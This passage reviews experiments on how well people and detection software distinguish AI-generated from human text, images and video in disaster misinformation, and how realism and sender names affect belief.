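GPT-2 and GPT-3 are several generations old. Today's models rarely write nonsense, so the two clues that worked in 2022 have probably lost most of their value.

### Readers who can tell

Some people who often use language models for writing are very good at recognising AI-generated articles. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge batches of English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each batch had 30 articles from publications such as the Associated Press and 30 that AI had written to the same headlines. On the first batch, the four freelancers who did not use language models for writing recognised 57 per cent of the AI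 articles and mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for AI (d' of about 0.1). The other five, who often used language models to write or edit, recognised 93 per cent of the AI articles and mistook 3 per cent of the human ones for AI (d' of about 3.3).

These five experts then judged four more batches, including AI articles that the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300.

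This seems to contradict Jakesch and colleagues, who found that no demographic group did better than the others. One difference is length, since the Airbnb profiles had only 30 to 60 words. But Russell's four inexperienced readers did no better with whole articles, so longer text isn't enough by itself. The experts knew to look for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure, and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical errors than AI does. The inexperienced readers believed the opposite, and took fancy words or a neutral tone as signs of AI. They were nearly as confident as the experts, at 4.03 against 4.39 on a five-point scale.

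Expertise and length probably work together, because an expert needs enough text to find the telltale signs. A 15-word post about a burst levee, for example, has no closing paragraph to examine. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and it would be a mistake to assume that their experts could judge one.

Individual experts varied more than the majority vote shows, which matters because someone scrolling through flood posts has no panel of five to consult. One expert recognised only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study, and none of the humanised ones. Another wrongly labelled 30 per cent of the human-written articles in one batch as AI-generated.

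Other experiments suggest that style holds information about authorship that most readers miss. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that people were unreliable at spotting AI-written public comments in Japanese, while software that measures style could tell them from human-written ones. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports a partial exception. In that study, 647 people judged whether a person or an AI had made decisions in economic games. They mostly could not tell from the decision alone, but did better than chance in nearly all the games once they also saw a written justification.

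Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help people recognise AI-written text. Shulman and colleagues found little evidence that people could recognise AI-written advice on diabetes and back pain. Neither living with the condition nor basic training in recognising AI text made a difference. If that carries over to disasters, a resident who has been through several floods may be better than most at judging whether a claim about the river is plausible, but no better at telling whether AI wrote it. The failure of basic training also suggests that Russell's experts owed their skill to long practice, which the public could not get from an emergency agency's leaflet.

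Outside the laboratory, people disagree about what AI writing sounds like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, examined 11,882 notices that editors of the English Wikipedia had placed on suspected AI text, along with 74 surveys of students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, whereas the editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people are often reacting to a mismatch between a text and its setting. An encyclopaedia should be neutral, so enthusiasm looks suspicious there. By the same logic, people may suspect AI when a flat official bulletin appears in a neighbourhood Facebook group or a frightened message appears on an agency's page.

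The study did not check whether the accusations were correct, and three editors placed about 70 per cent of the notices. It is therefore better evidence of why people become suspicious than of how common each reason is.

### Do people believe AI-written falsehoods more?

Readers who can't tell that AI wrote a false post might still disbelieve it. In 2023 Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani compared tweets by GPT-3 with tweets by real users. People recognised false tweets slightly more often when a human had written them, scoring 0.92 against 0.89 for the AI tweets, according to the summary by Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. If these scores are proportions, readers failed to recognise 11 in 100 false AI tweets and 8 in 100 false human ones. The difference is small,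 although the result became well known as evidence that AI misinforms better than people do.

Other early results differed. Bashardoust and colleagues tested false news about COVID-19 in the United States and found that people rated the AI-written items as less accurate than the human-written ones but were about as willing to share them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real foreign propaganda.

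In the largest test so far, people were almost equally likely to believe AI and human headlines. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, showed eight headlines about the war in Ukraine to 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Half of the headlines were true, and AI had produced half of each kind. People rated 47 per cent of the AI headlines as mostly or completely real, against 44 per cent of the human ones. Truth made a much larger difference. People gave the same rating to 57 per cent of true headlines and 34 per cent of false ones, which gives a d' of about 0.6.

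AI's small advantage applied to both true and false headlines. In countries that don't border Russia or Ukraine, AI authorship raised the average rating of true headlines from 2.57 to 2.64 on a four-point scale, and of false ones from 2.14 to 2.19. It therefore made people slightly more trusting overall without making true and false headlines harder to tell apart. If the experiment had included only false headlines, readers could have misinterpreted the result as evidence that AI is especially good at deceiving people. The study is limited because eight headlines are a small sample of what AI can write and because some of the material included AI-made pictures.

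Silje Susanne Alvestad, a linguist in Oslo, and her colleagues found a clearer preference for AI text. They asked Americans to rate disinformation without telling them who wrote it. The Americans rated the AI-written texts as more credible and more informative than the human-written ones, and significantly more of them wanted to keep reading the AI texts, as Jære reports in *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, a press article from early 2026. Alvestad was surprised that the AI texts did not score highly on emotional appeal. The article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so this result is hard to weigh against that of Stefkovics and Gere.

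An earlier paper from the same project offers a possible explanation. For *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots write a more persuasive version of each of 19 propaganda articles from before ChatGPT. The chatbots used more loaded language and more appeals to authority and fear, but a narrower range of techniques overall. The paper did not test readers. In Jære's article, Alvestad adds that the appeals to authority are usually generic, such as "according to researchers". Such a vague source could make a flood rumour sound well informed while giving readers nothing to check. But the chatbots were told to be more persuasive than the originals, so if readers do prefer such texts, the instructions may explain the preference as much as the use of AI does.

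Evidence from a real campaign suggests that AI mainly helps propagandists produce more content. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study of a website that began using AI to write its articles. The range of topics nearly doubled. When 880 American adults read articles from before or after the change, they found them equally persuasive and the site equally credible. If the same is true of disaster content, readers may be no more likely to believe any single AI-written rumour, but they will see more of them. This fits the signalling argument that AI matters because it makes convincing prose easy to produce.

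### CrisisFake: detection software on disaster posts

None of these experiments used disaster posts. The closest test, in *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), was of software rather than people. Emergency services already use software to find requests for help and reports of damage on social media, and Zhou and Zhan tested whether another program could filter out AI-written posts first.

The researchers started with 3,000 real posts from nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey and the 2013 Bohol earthquake in the Philippines, and made three further versions of each.

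| Version | How it was made | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A person wrote it | "the number of victims of an earthquake has grown up to 319" |
| Proofread | AI corrected only obvious errors | "has grown to 319" |
| Factual AI | AI wrote a new post from a list of the facts | "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say" |
| Emotional AI | AI added fear, sadness, anger or hope to the factual AI version | "A worrying development: At least 319 people were killed" |

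The first two versions count as human and the other two as AI. Zhou and Zhan generated the factual version with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model they had trained further on crisis posts. They gave it the facts but not the original wording, so it could not copy a person's phrasing. All four versions are meant to report the same facts, so CrisisFake tests whether text came from a person or an AI, not whether it is true.

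Each detector gives a post a score, and a higher score means that AI is more likely to have written it. Zhou and Zhan summarise performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI post scores higher than a randomly chosen human post. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that ranks posts at random has 0.5. A figure below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human posts as more AI-like than AI posts. If the scores follow the two bell curves behind d', the measures are related by

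AUROC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A d' of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a d' of 1 gives 0.76.

Zhou and Zhan tested three existing detection methods with models from five families, in 14 combinations, and only two combinations did better than chance. AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, where 0.5 is chance. Two of the methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that AI text is more predictable. The third asks a language model who wrote the post.

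OSM-Det, a detector designed for social media, reached 0.521. At its normal setting it flagged 39.0 per cent of the AI posts and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. Changing the threshold could not make such detectors useful, because their scores barely distinguished AI posts from human ones. When Zhou and Zhan set thresholds to keep false alarms near 5 per cent, the best of the 14 combinations flagged 3.6 per cent of AI posts and 5.5 per cent of human ones.

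Retraining the last stage of OSM-Det on posts from other disasters then raised AUROC to 0.817, equivalent to a d' of about 1.3, even though the detector had not been trained on any posts from the nine test disasters.

Zhou and Zhan checked what the detector had learned. They built a crude classifier that had no access to the words themselves and used only seven surface features: a leftover retweet marker, user mentions, hashtags, links, long dashes, and the number of words and characters. They also removed most of the differences in these features from the posts and retrained the detector.

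| AUROC | All four versions | Original against factual AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained OSM-Det | 0.817 | 0.733 |
| Seven surface features only | 0.733 | 0.784 |
| Retrained OSM-Det after removal of surface differences | 0.735 | 0.594 |

In the comparison between original posts and factual AI posts, the seven features beat the retrained detector. Many of the differences between the two sets of posts came from how Zhou and Zhan built the collection. For example, they deleted user names that the AI had invented, which left a stray "RT" in 10.8 per cent of AI posts and in none of the human ones. Removing such traces lowered the detector's AUROC in this comparison from 0.733 to 0.594. This eliminated about 60 per cent of its advantage over chance and left a d' of roughly 0.3.

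Like Jakesch's readers, the detector relied on features with no dependable link to authorship. Those features happened to work in this collection, but a faker who used another tool would leave different traces. Tone also affected detection, with one version of Fast-DetectGPT catching 3.0 per cent of the factual AI posts but only 1.1 per cent of the emotional ones.

The results may not hold for every kind of AI text. One small model wrote nearly all the AI posts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, repaired those that reviewers had flagged. Zhou and Zhan had also trained the small model to imitate real crisis posts, so it is a fair stand-in for a determined faker. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's ordinary prose may be easier to catch. CrisisFake does not show how well people would do on the same posts, but the original posts average 15 words, far fewer than the profiles in which Jakesch's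 readers failed to detect AI writing.

### The cost of false accusations

During Hurricane Harvey, residents posted requests for rescue with their addresses. Zhou and Zhan point out that fake requests could send boats to the wrong place, but that a filter could discard real ones. That risk depends on how many posts are AI-written. Suppose a feed has 10,000 posts and AI wrote 500 of them. At the rates from CrisisFake, three of the detectors would give these results.

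| Detector | AI posts flagged, out of 500 | Human posts flagged, out of 9,500 | Share of flagged posts that AI wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSM-Det at its normal setting | 195 | 3,591 | 5% |
| Best of the 14 combinations at a strict setting | 18 | 523 | 3% |
| Retrained OSM-Det at a strict setting | 141 | 162 | 47% |

A post flagged by OSM-Det at its normal setting is hardly more likely to be AI-written than any other post in the feed. Even the retrained detector, despite its impressive score, flags more human-written posts than AI-written ones. Some of the AI-written posts it flags would also be true.

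People who write in a second language may be doubted whether or not they use a chatbot. If they post in their own English, errors may make readers trust them less, as happened with tweets and news articles. Some of Jakesch's readers also took errors as a sign of a poor AI. If they use a chatbot to correct or translate the message, readers may accuse them of faking all of it. Either reaction could keep help from reaching a flood victim who asks for it.

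Light proofreading with software seems fairly safe. In CrisisFake, it barely changed the detectors' scores, though it left about half of the posts unchanged. Translation is riskier. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which accuracy on human-written text fell from 96 to 76 per cent when software had translated the text into English. The extra errors affect people like the Nepali speaker whose translated plea is true.

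Human readers can be unfair in similar ways. In the published version of their election study, Williams and colleagues found that participants who mistook more AI posts for human writing also mistook more human posts for AI. They attribute this partly to the design, because participants probably expected about half of the posts to be AI-written and answered accordingly. People who have heard that a disaster feed is full of fakes may also judge posts to fit that expectation. Suspicion can harm writers even without a formal accusation. Shulman and colleagues describe earlier research on Airbnb profiles in which people distrusted hosts they suspected of using AI, but only when they saw AI-written and human-written profiles side by side, as readers of disaster feeds see posts of both kinds.

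Zhou and Zhan conclude that text detectors should not be gatekeepers for disaster information and could serve at most as one uncertain signal among several. They recommend checking claims against other reports, images, locations and the account's history. A dispatcher who doubts a plea for help can call the number in it or look for a second report from the same street. These checks take longer than judging the grammar, but they can establish whether anyone is trapped.

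## Experiments on images and video

Much disaster content is visual. *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026), for example, describes AI-made and recycled disaster videos from Venezuela and China. Realism is a surface credibility cue in images and video, as good grammar is in text. It can come from believable light and texture, water that moves naturally, or the shaky, badly framed look of a phone recording.

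Most experiments on realism ask people whether a picture or clip is real or AI-made, so they measure judgements about its origin. In the results below, a negative c means people leaned towards answering "AI", and a positive c means they leaned towards "real".

### Still pictures

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 people made in an online game in August 2024. Players saw 15 pictures, one at a time, from a pool of about 350 real photographs and 700 AI-made pictures. They were right 62 per cent of the time.

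The players had some ability to tell AI pictures from photographs. They caught 63 per cent of the AI pictures and mistook roughly 40 per cent of the photographs for AI, a d' of about 0.6. Roca and colleagues call the players' overall accuracy slightly better than flipping a coin, but a coin is the wrong baseline because about two-thirds of the pictures that players saw were AI-made. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have been right about 68 per cent of the time.

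Players did best with people and worst with natural and urban landscapes, which are closer to images of a flooded valley or street. The gap was modest, with success rates of 65 per cent for faces and 59 per cent for landscapes, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues attribute the gap to people's skill with faces, which makes small abnormalities easier to notice. Even so, players missed most of the faces made with generative adversarial networks, an older technique. Those images imitated amateur snapshots.

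The AI pictures that most often fooled players looked realistic but not professional. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have come to associate AI with an over-refined, studio-like look. A faker can avoid that look by asking for an amateur picture, and most genuine flood pictures look amateur too. Players also failed to spot most of the photographs in which AI had replaced a single object. Someone could add floodwater to a photograph of a real street in the same way.

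Real photographs can look fake. The three pictures that players most often got wrong were all real, and only 12.6 per cent of answers for the hardest one were right. It showed US troops in Afghanistan in odd light, with a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter. People could also mistake a real photograph of an orange sky over a wildfire for a fake.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a later web experiment with a newer generator, Midjourney v7. The 165 participants judged sets of 20 pictures and were right 54 per cent of the time. Pavão had picked the most convincing AI pictures by hand. Every picture showed a man or a woman, so the result is weak evidence of how well people judge landscapes.

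The still pictures closest to disaster content come from an experiment on legal evidence, *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026). In it, 136 people judged photographs of the kind that turn up in insurance claims and consumer disputes, along with AI versions, not hand-picked, from six generators. People were right 64.8 per cent of the time, but accuracy varied widely between generators. They recognised 93 per cent of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83 per cent of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but between 48 and 53 per cent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, Flux-2-Max and GPT-Image-1.5, about what guessing would give.

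One category in the experiment was environmental damage, which includes damage from the weather. People missed 27.6 per cent of the AI pictures in it and rejected 38.6 per cent of the real ones. That gives a d' of about 0.9 and a c of about −0.15, compared with 0.8 and almost zero for all the categories together, so people were slightly better at judging these pictures but also more suspicious of them. The difference is small, and generators whose images are easy to detect inflate the d'. Högemann, Betke and Thomas, in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, tested 104 people on landscapes, buildings and interiors. Tan and colleagues report that detection in that study also fell substantially for the more advanced generators.

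Pictures shared during a disaster have often passed through several phones and apps before anyone judges them. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that sending pictures over the internet or re-digitising them made people consistently worse at detection and less sure of their answers.

### Video

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of about seven seconds each. Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The researchers made clips on environmental topics such as wildfires and hurricanes, including one that looked like handheld footage of a hurricane shot through a car windscreen. After a pilot test, they kept seven of their eight environmental topics.

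Participants classified 62.5 per cent of the clips correctly (d' = 0.66) and showed no bias towards calling them real or AI-made. Accuracy was lowest for environmental clips, at 57.8 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for health and 65.9 per cent for entertainment. Participants recognised only 54 per cent of the AI-made environmental clips. Some of the environmental topics were calm, such as endangered animals, so the figure is only a rough guide to how people would judge a clip of a hurricane.

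Nature scenes were also the hardest in an experiment by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (*Synthetic Realities*, 2025), in which 87 people judged 36 silent clips. Half the clips were real, and the researchers made the other half in three ways.

| Type of clip | Tool | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real footage | None | 64% |
| A still picture set in motion | LTX Video | 79% |
| Real footage extended beyond its frame | Wan VACE | 49% |
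| A clip made from a written prompt | Veo 3 | 43% |

People recognised only about 48 per cent of the real environmental footage as real. Across all themes, they answered "AI" for about 57 per cent of the AI clips and 36 per cent of the real ones, which is fewer than half of all answers. These averages don't support the general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic that Sarfraz and colleagues infer. The suspicion was specific to some scenes, and with only 18 real clips across three themes, a few odd-looking ones could account for it. Each method also used a different tool, so Veo 3 may have done well because it is a better model, not because prompts make more convincing clips than still pictures do.

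In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 40 people could tell AI-generated clips from real ones. The clips lasted five seconds and showed scenes such as a match going into a glass of water or a leopard in snow, with nobody identifiable. The AI versions came from Veo 3.1, and viewers were right 66.4 per cent of the time.

| Experiment | What people judged | Generators | Age of the generators in December 2026 | Correct answers |
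| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roca and colleagues | People, landscapes, objects | DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and others | Over two years | 62% |
| Pavão | Men and women | Midjourney v7 | At least a year | 54% |
| Tan and colleagues | Damage, defects, receipts | Six, including Gemini-3-Pro-Image | About a year | 65% |
| Xue and colleagues | Health, environment and entertainment clips | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | At least a year | 62% |
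| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature clips | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | At least a year | 60% |
| Shi and colleagues | Physics, wildlife, food and sport clips | Veo 3.1 | Over a year | 66% |

The researchers chose their material differently, so the percentages do not show a trend over time. Pavão kept the hardest AI pictures, while Xue and colleagues dropped clips of unsuitable difficulty after their pilot. People would probably do worse with material from today's generators. An expert told CBS News in July 2026 that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other familiar signs had largely disappeared.

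### Confidence and sharing

In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, participants expected on average to get 61.9 per cent of the clips right and got 62.5 per cent. These averages are close because overconfident and underconfident participants offset each other. The least accurate group, about a quarter of participants, expected 59 per cent and scored 45, while the most accurate group expected 64 per cent and scored 82. Part of the gap is luck, because some people will do badly by chance in a test of 18 clips, but confidence was still clearly a poor predictor of skill.

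Xue and colleagues distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: expecting too high a score, ranking oneself too high against other people, and being too sure of individual judgements. Participants ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high on average. But when the researchers analysed all three kinds together, only being too sure of individual judgements was associated with a greater willingness to share. Participants one standard deviation higher on this measure were 0.33 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to send the clips to family or friends.

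Excessive certainty was associated with more willingness to share clips that people thought were real and less willingness to share those they thought were AI-generated. If that holds in a disaster, the people most likely to pass on a fake flood video are those who feel sure it is genuine, and a general reminder to be careful may not influence them. However, the finding is a correlation, and most of the clips showed everyday scenes. In a disaster, someone who is unsure whether a flood video is real may send it to a relative anyway because they think it safer to pass on the warning.

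People who used AI tools more, or rated their own AI literacy higher, did better at the task but also overrated themselves more. Older people did worse but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) likewise found that the ability to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones (d') falls with age, while bias toward either answer (c) stays close to zero from people's twenties to their sixties.

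### Time and attention

Hurried viewers probably miss more fakes. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, and their fast answers were about as accurate as guessing, while slower ones were more often right. Matthew Groh, whose picture test had more than 50,000 participants, told Kellogg Insight that someone scrolling through a feed might miss a fake they would spot if they studied the picture.

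Tan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, were right 72 per cent of the time, while the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, were right 61 per cent of the time. Both results can be true, because even these fast answers took longer than Pavão's average. A few more seconds may help, whereas taking two minutes probably means that the viewer finds the picture difficult. The researchers did not set the viewing time in either experiment, so answer times may reflect how difficult the pictures were rather than affect accuracy.

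Attention matters as well as time. Shi and colleagues tracked viewers' eyes while they watched 20 clips to describe them, and then another 20 to spot the AI-made ones. When looking for fakes, viewers of AI clips moved their eyes in longer jumps and rested on each point more briefly. In one clip, a balloon bursts while one stick turns into two elsewhere in the frame. Viewers who were only describing the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for AI paid more attention to the stick.

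Where people looked had more to do with whether they thought a clip was real than with whether it was, which made almost no difference. When viewers took an AI clip for real, they had looked at more points than when they caught it. Shi and colleagues suggest that they kept searching for a flaw and accepted the clip when they found none. The sample was small, and viewers always did the detection task second, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference between the tasks. But the balloon example suggests how people could miss a flaw in a flood video, since someone who wants to know whether a bridge is still standing will look at the bridge and not at a car changing colour at the edge of the frame.

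### Realism and belief in false headlines

People can fail to notice that AI made a picture and still disbelieve the story that comes with it. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) measured belief directly in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. They took 20 photograph-like AI images from a Midjourney forum and wrote a false headline to fit each, then added 20 true headlines with real photographs. The topics were animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The 212 American participants first rated how realistic and surprising each image was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. They later rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10.

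Each extra point of image realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence strength with 0.29 points more. Belief did not depend on how surprising the image was. A realistic picture of floodwater may lend little support to a headline about a particular dam, while a picture of that dam breaking supports it directly. In the elaboration likelihood model, the second picture works as an argument as well as a cue.

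Participants rated realism before they saw the headline, so belief in the story cannot have affected their ratings. But Guo and colleagues did not pair the same headline with images that differed in realism, and the headlines with more realistic images may have been more plausible. Every false headline had an AI image and every true headline had a photograph, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the image being AI-generated from the effect of the headline being false.

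Corrections worked equally well however realistic the image looked. After participants read which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the image's realism no longer predicted belief. A realistic image may therefore do most of its harm before a correction arrives, and in a disaster the correction can come too late.

### Does training help?

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tests whether advice to look for visual flaws improves people's discernment or only makes them say "AI" more often. Intelligence analysts studied 50 AI-made images showing five categories of flaw. They also studied seven real images with ordinary defects, such as poor focus, so that they would not take every defect as proof of AI. Their ability to tell AI-made images from real ones (d') rose by 0.36. Their response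 bias (c) moved by −0.12, towards answering "AI", but this shift was small enough to be due to chance.

The training therefore improved discernment, but even a small shift in c could affect who benefits. Suppose viewers start at about the level of Xue's participants, with a d' of 0.66 and no bias toward either answer, and their d' and c then change by the same amounts as the analysts' did.

| | Before training | After training |
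| --- | --- | --- |
| AI pictures recognised | 63% | 74% |
| Real pictures wrongly called AI | 37% | 35% |

These viewers would catch many more fakes but would doubt real pictures almost as often as before. If c had not changed, they would wrongly doubt roughly 31 per cent of real pictures.

Researchers at the Australian National University also trained people to look at six characteristics of AI-generated faces, and some reached "near-perfect accuracy", as Yildirim reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (2026). This training can't be applied to a picture without faces, such as one of a flooded field. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the paper from Groh's experiment, gives examples of other flaws, including a woman holding a sandwich in an unlikely way and a shirt with unreadable writing. Lists of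 flaws also go out of date as generators improve. Practice alone helps little, since people got no better over Tan's 20 pictures and only slightly better when they repeated Pavão's test.

Paying attention to the image may help a little. Guo and colleagues had a separate group of 150 people judge the same headlines without rating the images first. This group believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41 against 4.14) and the true ones about as much, so the people who had rated the images were a little more discerning and not just more sceptical. The effect is small and comes from comparing two separately recruited groups, but a prompt to look again at the picture takes little effort and does not require a list of flaws to look for.

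People can also ask a chatbot whether an image is real. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested never rejected a real photograph, but they detected only 6 per cent of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Newer models do far better, at least on portraits. In *Frontier vision-language models*, the best model reached a d' of up to 3.4, well above that of young adults, but the models had biases that people did not. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also called 22.7 per cent of the real photographs AI. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 68 per cent of the real ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol tended to answer "real". Two people who ask different chatbots about the same genuine flood photograph may therefore get opposite answers.

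### The cost of constant scepticism

Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, a communication researcher and one of Xue's co-authors, argues in an August 2026 article from UC Davis that constant scepticism is itself a burden. People used to save mental effort by believing what they saw. If they must now question every picture, each of them does extra mental work because of a problem that platforms profit from and could reduce. Shen compares online media to a reservoir that a few polluters can spoil for everyone.

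This is an argument, not an experimental result. The article describes two studies by Shen and her colleagues, but one developed a scale for measuring media literacy and the other analysed more than 28,000 AI-made images from Instagram. The image study found three kinds of giveaway: unnatural physical features, impossible behaviour and implausible settings. These work well on "Shrimp Jesus", a viral series of images that combined Jesus with shrimp. They work less well on images of disasters, which make real settings implausible. For example, the house that survived in Nuwakot would look suspicious because it stood alone in a valley that the flood had swept clean.

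The experiments support part of Shen's case, because people who look for fakes reject many real photographs. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), an early test of AI images, participants rejected a third of the real photographs. In Tan's experiment, they rejected nearly 39 per cent of the real photographs of environmental damage. In a disaster, a rejected photograph might show a blocked road or a trapped family.

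People's descriptions of their own scepticism are a poor guide to how they judge pictures. *Bridging the Gap* asked participants what they would answer if they couldn't decide. Among those who had judged what the study calls special scenarios, as opposed to everyday life, 89 per cent said "AI", yet the group had taken about 60 per cent of the AI pictures for real. They may have felt sceptical in general but trusted most of the individual pictures.

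### What quizzes leave out

Almost all these results come from quizzes, in which people know they are looking for fakes. Shi and colleagues found that this knowledge alone changes how people watch. Someone scrolling through flood videos may never ask whether AI made them, so the quizzes probably overstate both how many fakes people would catch in a feed and how many real pictures they would reject.

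Fakes are also far more common in quizzes than in most feeds. At the error rates for Tan's environmental pictures, if half of all the pictures are AI-made, 65 per cent of those that people call AI really are. If only 50 pictures out of 1,000 were AI-made, people would, at the same rates, correctly call 36 of them AI but also call 367 real ones AI, so they would be right only 9 per cent of the time when they called a picture AI. People would probably call pictures AI less often where fakes are rare, but a quiz in which half the pictures are always fake cannot measure how much less often.

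Most of the quizzes also leave out the caption and the sender, and the clips that Xue, Sarfraz and their colleagues showed had no sound. These omissions make the task harder in some ways, because a caption that names a street gives people something to check. They also remove the most common way of misleading people with real footage. The reversed landslide video from Atami would count as "real" in any of these quizzes, and a viewer with a perfect score could still believe that it showed Nepal.

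## Experiments on the sender: reputation, badges and marks of origin

In a real social media feed, a flood picture appears under the name of the account that posted it. That name could help readers judge the post now that grammar and realism no longer can, since a chatbot can imitate a weather service's prose but not its record of accurate forecasts. But a trusted name may also make people believe false posts, so it improves their judgement only if it raises belief in true posts more than in false ones.

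### Known names and belief

In *Tweeting is Believing?*, Morris, Counts and colleagues (2012) surveyed Twitter users about what makes a tweet credible, then varied several features of tweets in two experiments. Readers were poor at judging truth from the content alone and relied on shortcuts such as the user name. A user name is a weak basis for trust, because anyone can open an account during a storm and call it County Flood Watch. The researchers also discuss how people who tweet could use the findings to seem more credible.

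Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested whether showing a headline's publisher helps people tell true headlines from false ones. They showed 562 Americans 24 real headlines, half true and half false, laid out as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, and a third saw both the address and a large banner with the publisher's logo. The gap between belief in true and false headlines did not differ significantly between the groups. A repeat with 1,845 people, which compared only the grey type and the banner, also found no effect.

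The likely reason is that readers could already guess much of what they would have learned from the logo. Even without seeing the publisher, people tended to find headlines from trusted outlets more plausible than those from distrusted outlets. Trust in the publisher and the plausibility of the headline correlated at 0.73 across the 24 headlines. In a broader set of 600 headlines, the correlation was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another.

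The publisher's name did affect belief when it clashed with the headline. In a further experiment with 2,007 people, naming a trusted outlet raised belief in its less plausible headlines, and naming a distrusted one lowered belief in its more plausible headlines. The second effect can do harm, because many of those plausible headlines are true. Dias and colleagues checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood. They could not settle the other 21. If naming the site lowered belief in each headline by ten percentage points, 100 readers who saw them all would reject true headlines 650 more times and partly false ones 340 more times.

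The sender should matter more for disaster reports than for these headlines, most of which are political. "Bridge Road is under water" is plausible during a flood whoever posts it, so a reader can infer little about its source from the text. But readers who trusted known names more would also discount reports from residents, who often see the water first and whose accounts most readers don't know.

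### A trusted name on a false message

In 2018 a video on WhatsApp appeared to show the BBC reporting the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO. A company had made it, with an actor and a copy of a BBC studio, to see how its clients would react to a disaster. The original carried a notice that it was fiction, but the viral copies did not. The BBC issued a clarification, but the clip spread again four years later. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* to introduce the term "deceptive source misattribution", which means presenting false content as the work of a reputable source.

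They tested its effect on 2,580 WhatsApp users in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw one realistic mock-up of a message about either climate change or voter identification. The message was true or false, and it carried either no source or a BBC News logo and link. Participants rated its accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

| Average rating | No source | BBC News | Increase |
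| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True message | 1.84 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| False message | 1.65 | 1.89 | 0.24 |

The BBC's name raised belief in both true and false messages, and people found a false message with the logo about as credible as a true one without it. The effect was small, averaging about 0.2 points across all messages, and the presence of a source explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

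Dividing the differences by the overall standard deviation of 1.15 gives a rough equivalent of the signal detection measures. Discernment (d') was about 0.17 without a source and 0.11 with the BBC's name, while response bias (c) shifted by about 0.18 towards belief. Vaccari and colleagues write that the source "disrupted" discernment, but the change was well within what chance would produce, and discernment was already low without a source. One false message claimed that the Sun's natural cycle would lower the Earth's temperature by 2°C this century, while the true version gave a fall of 0.1 to 0.2°C, and few readers could have told which was right. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a forged name makes people more trusting than that it makes them less discerning.

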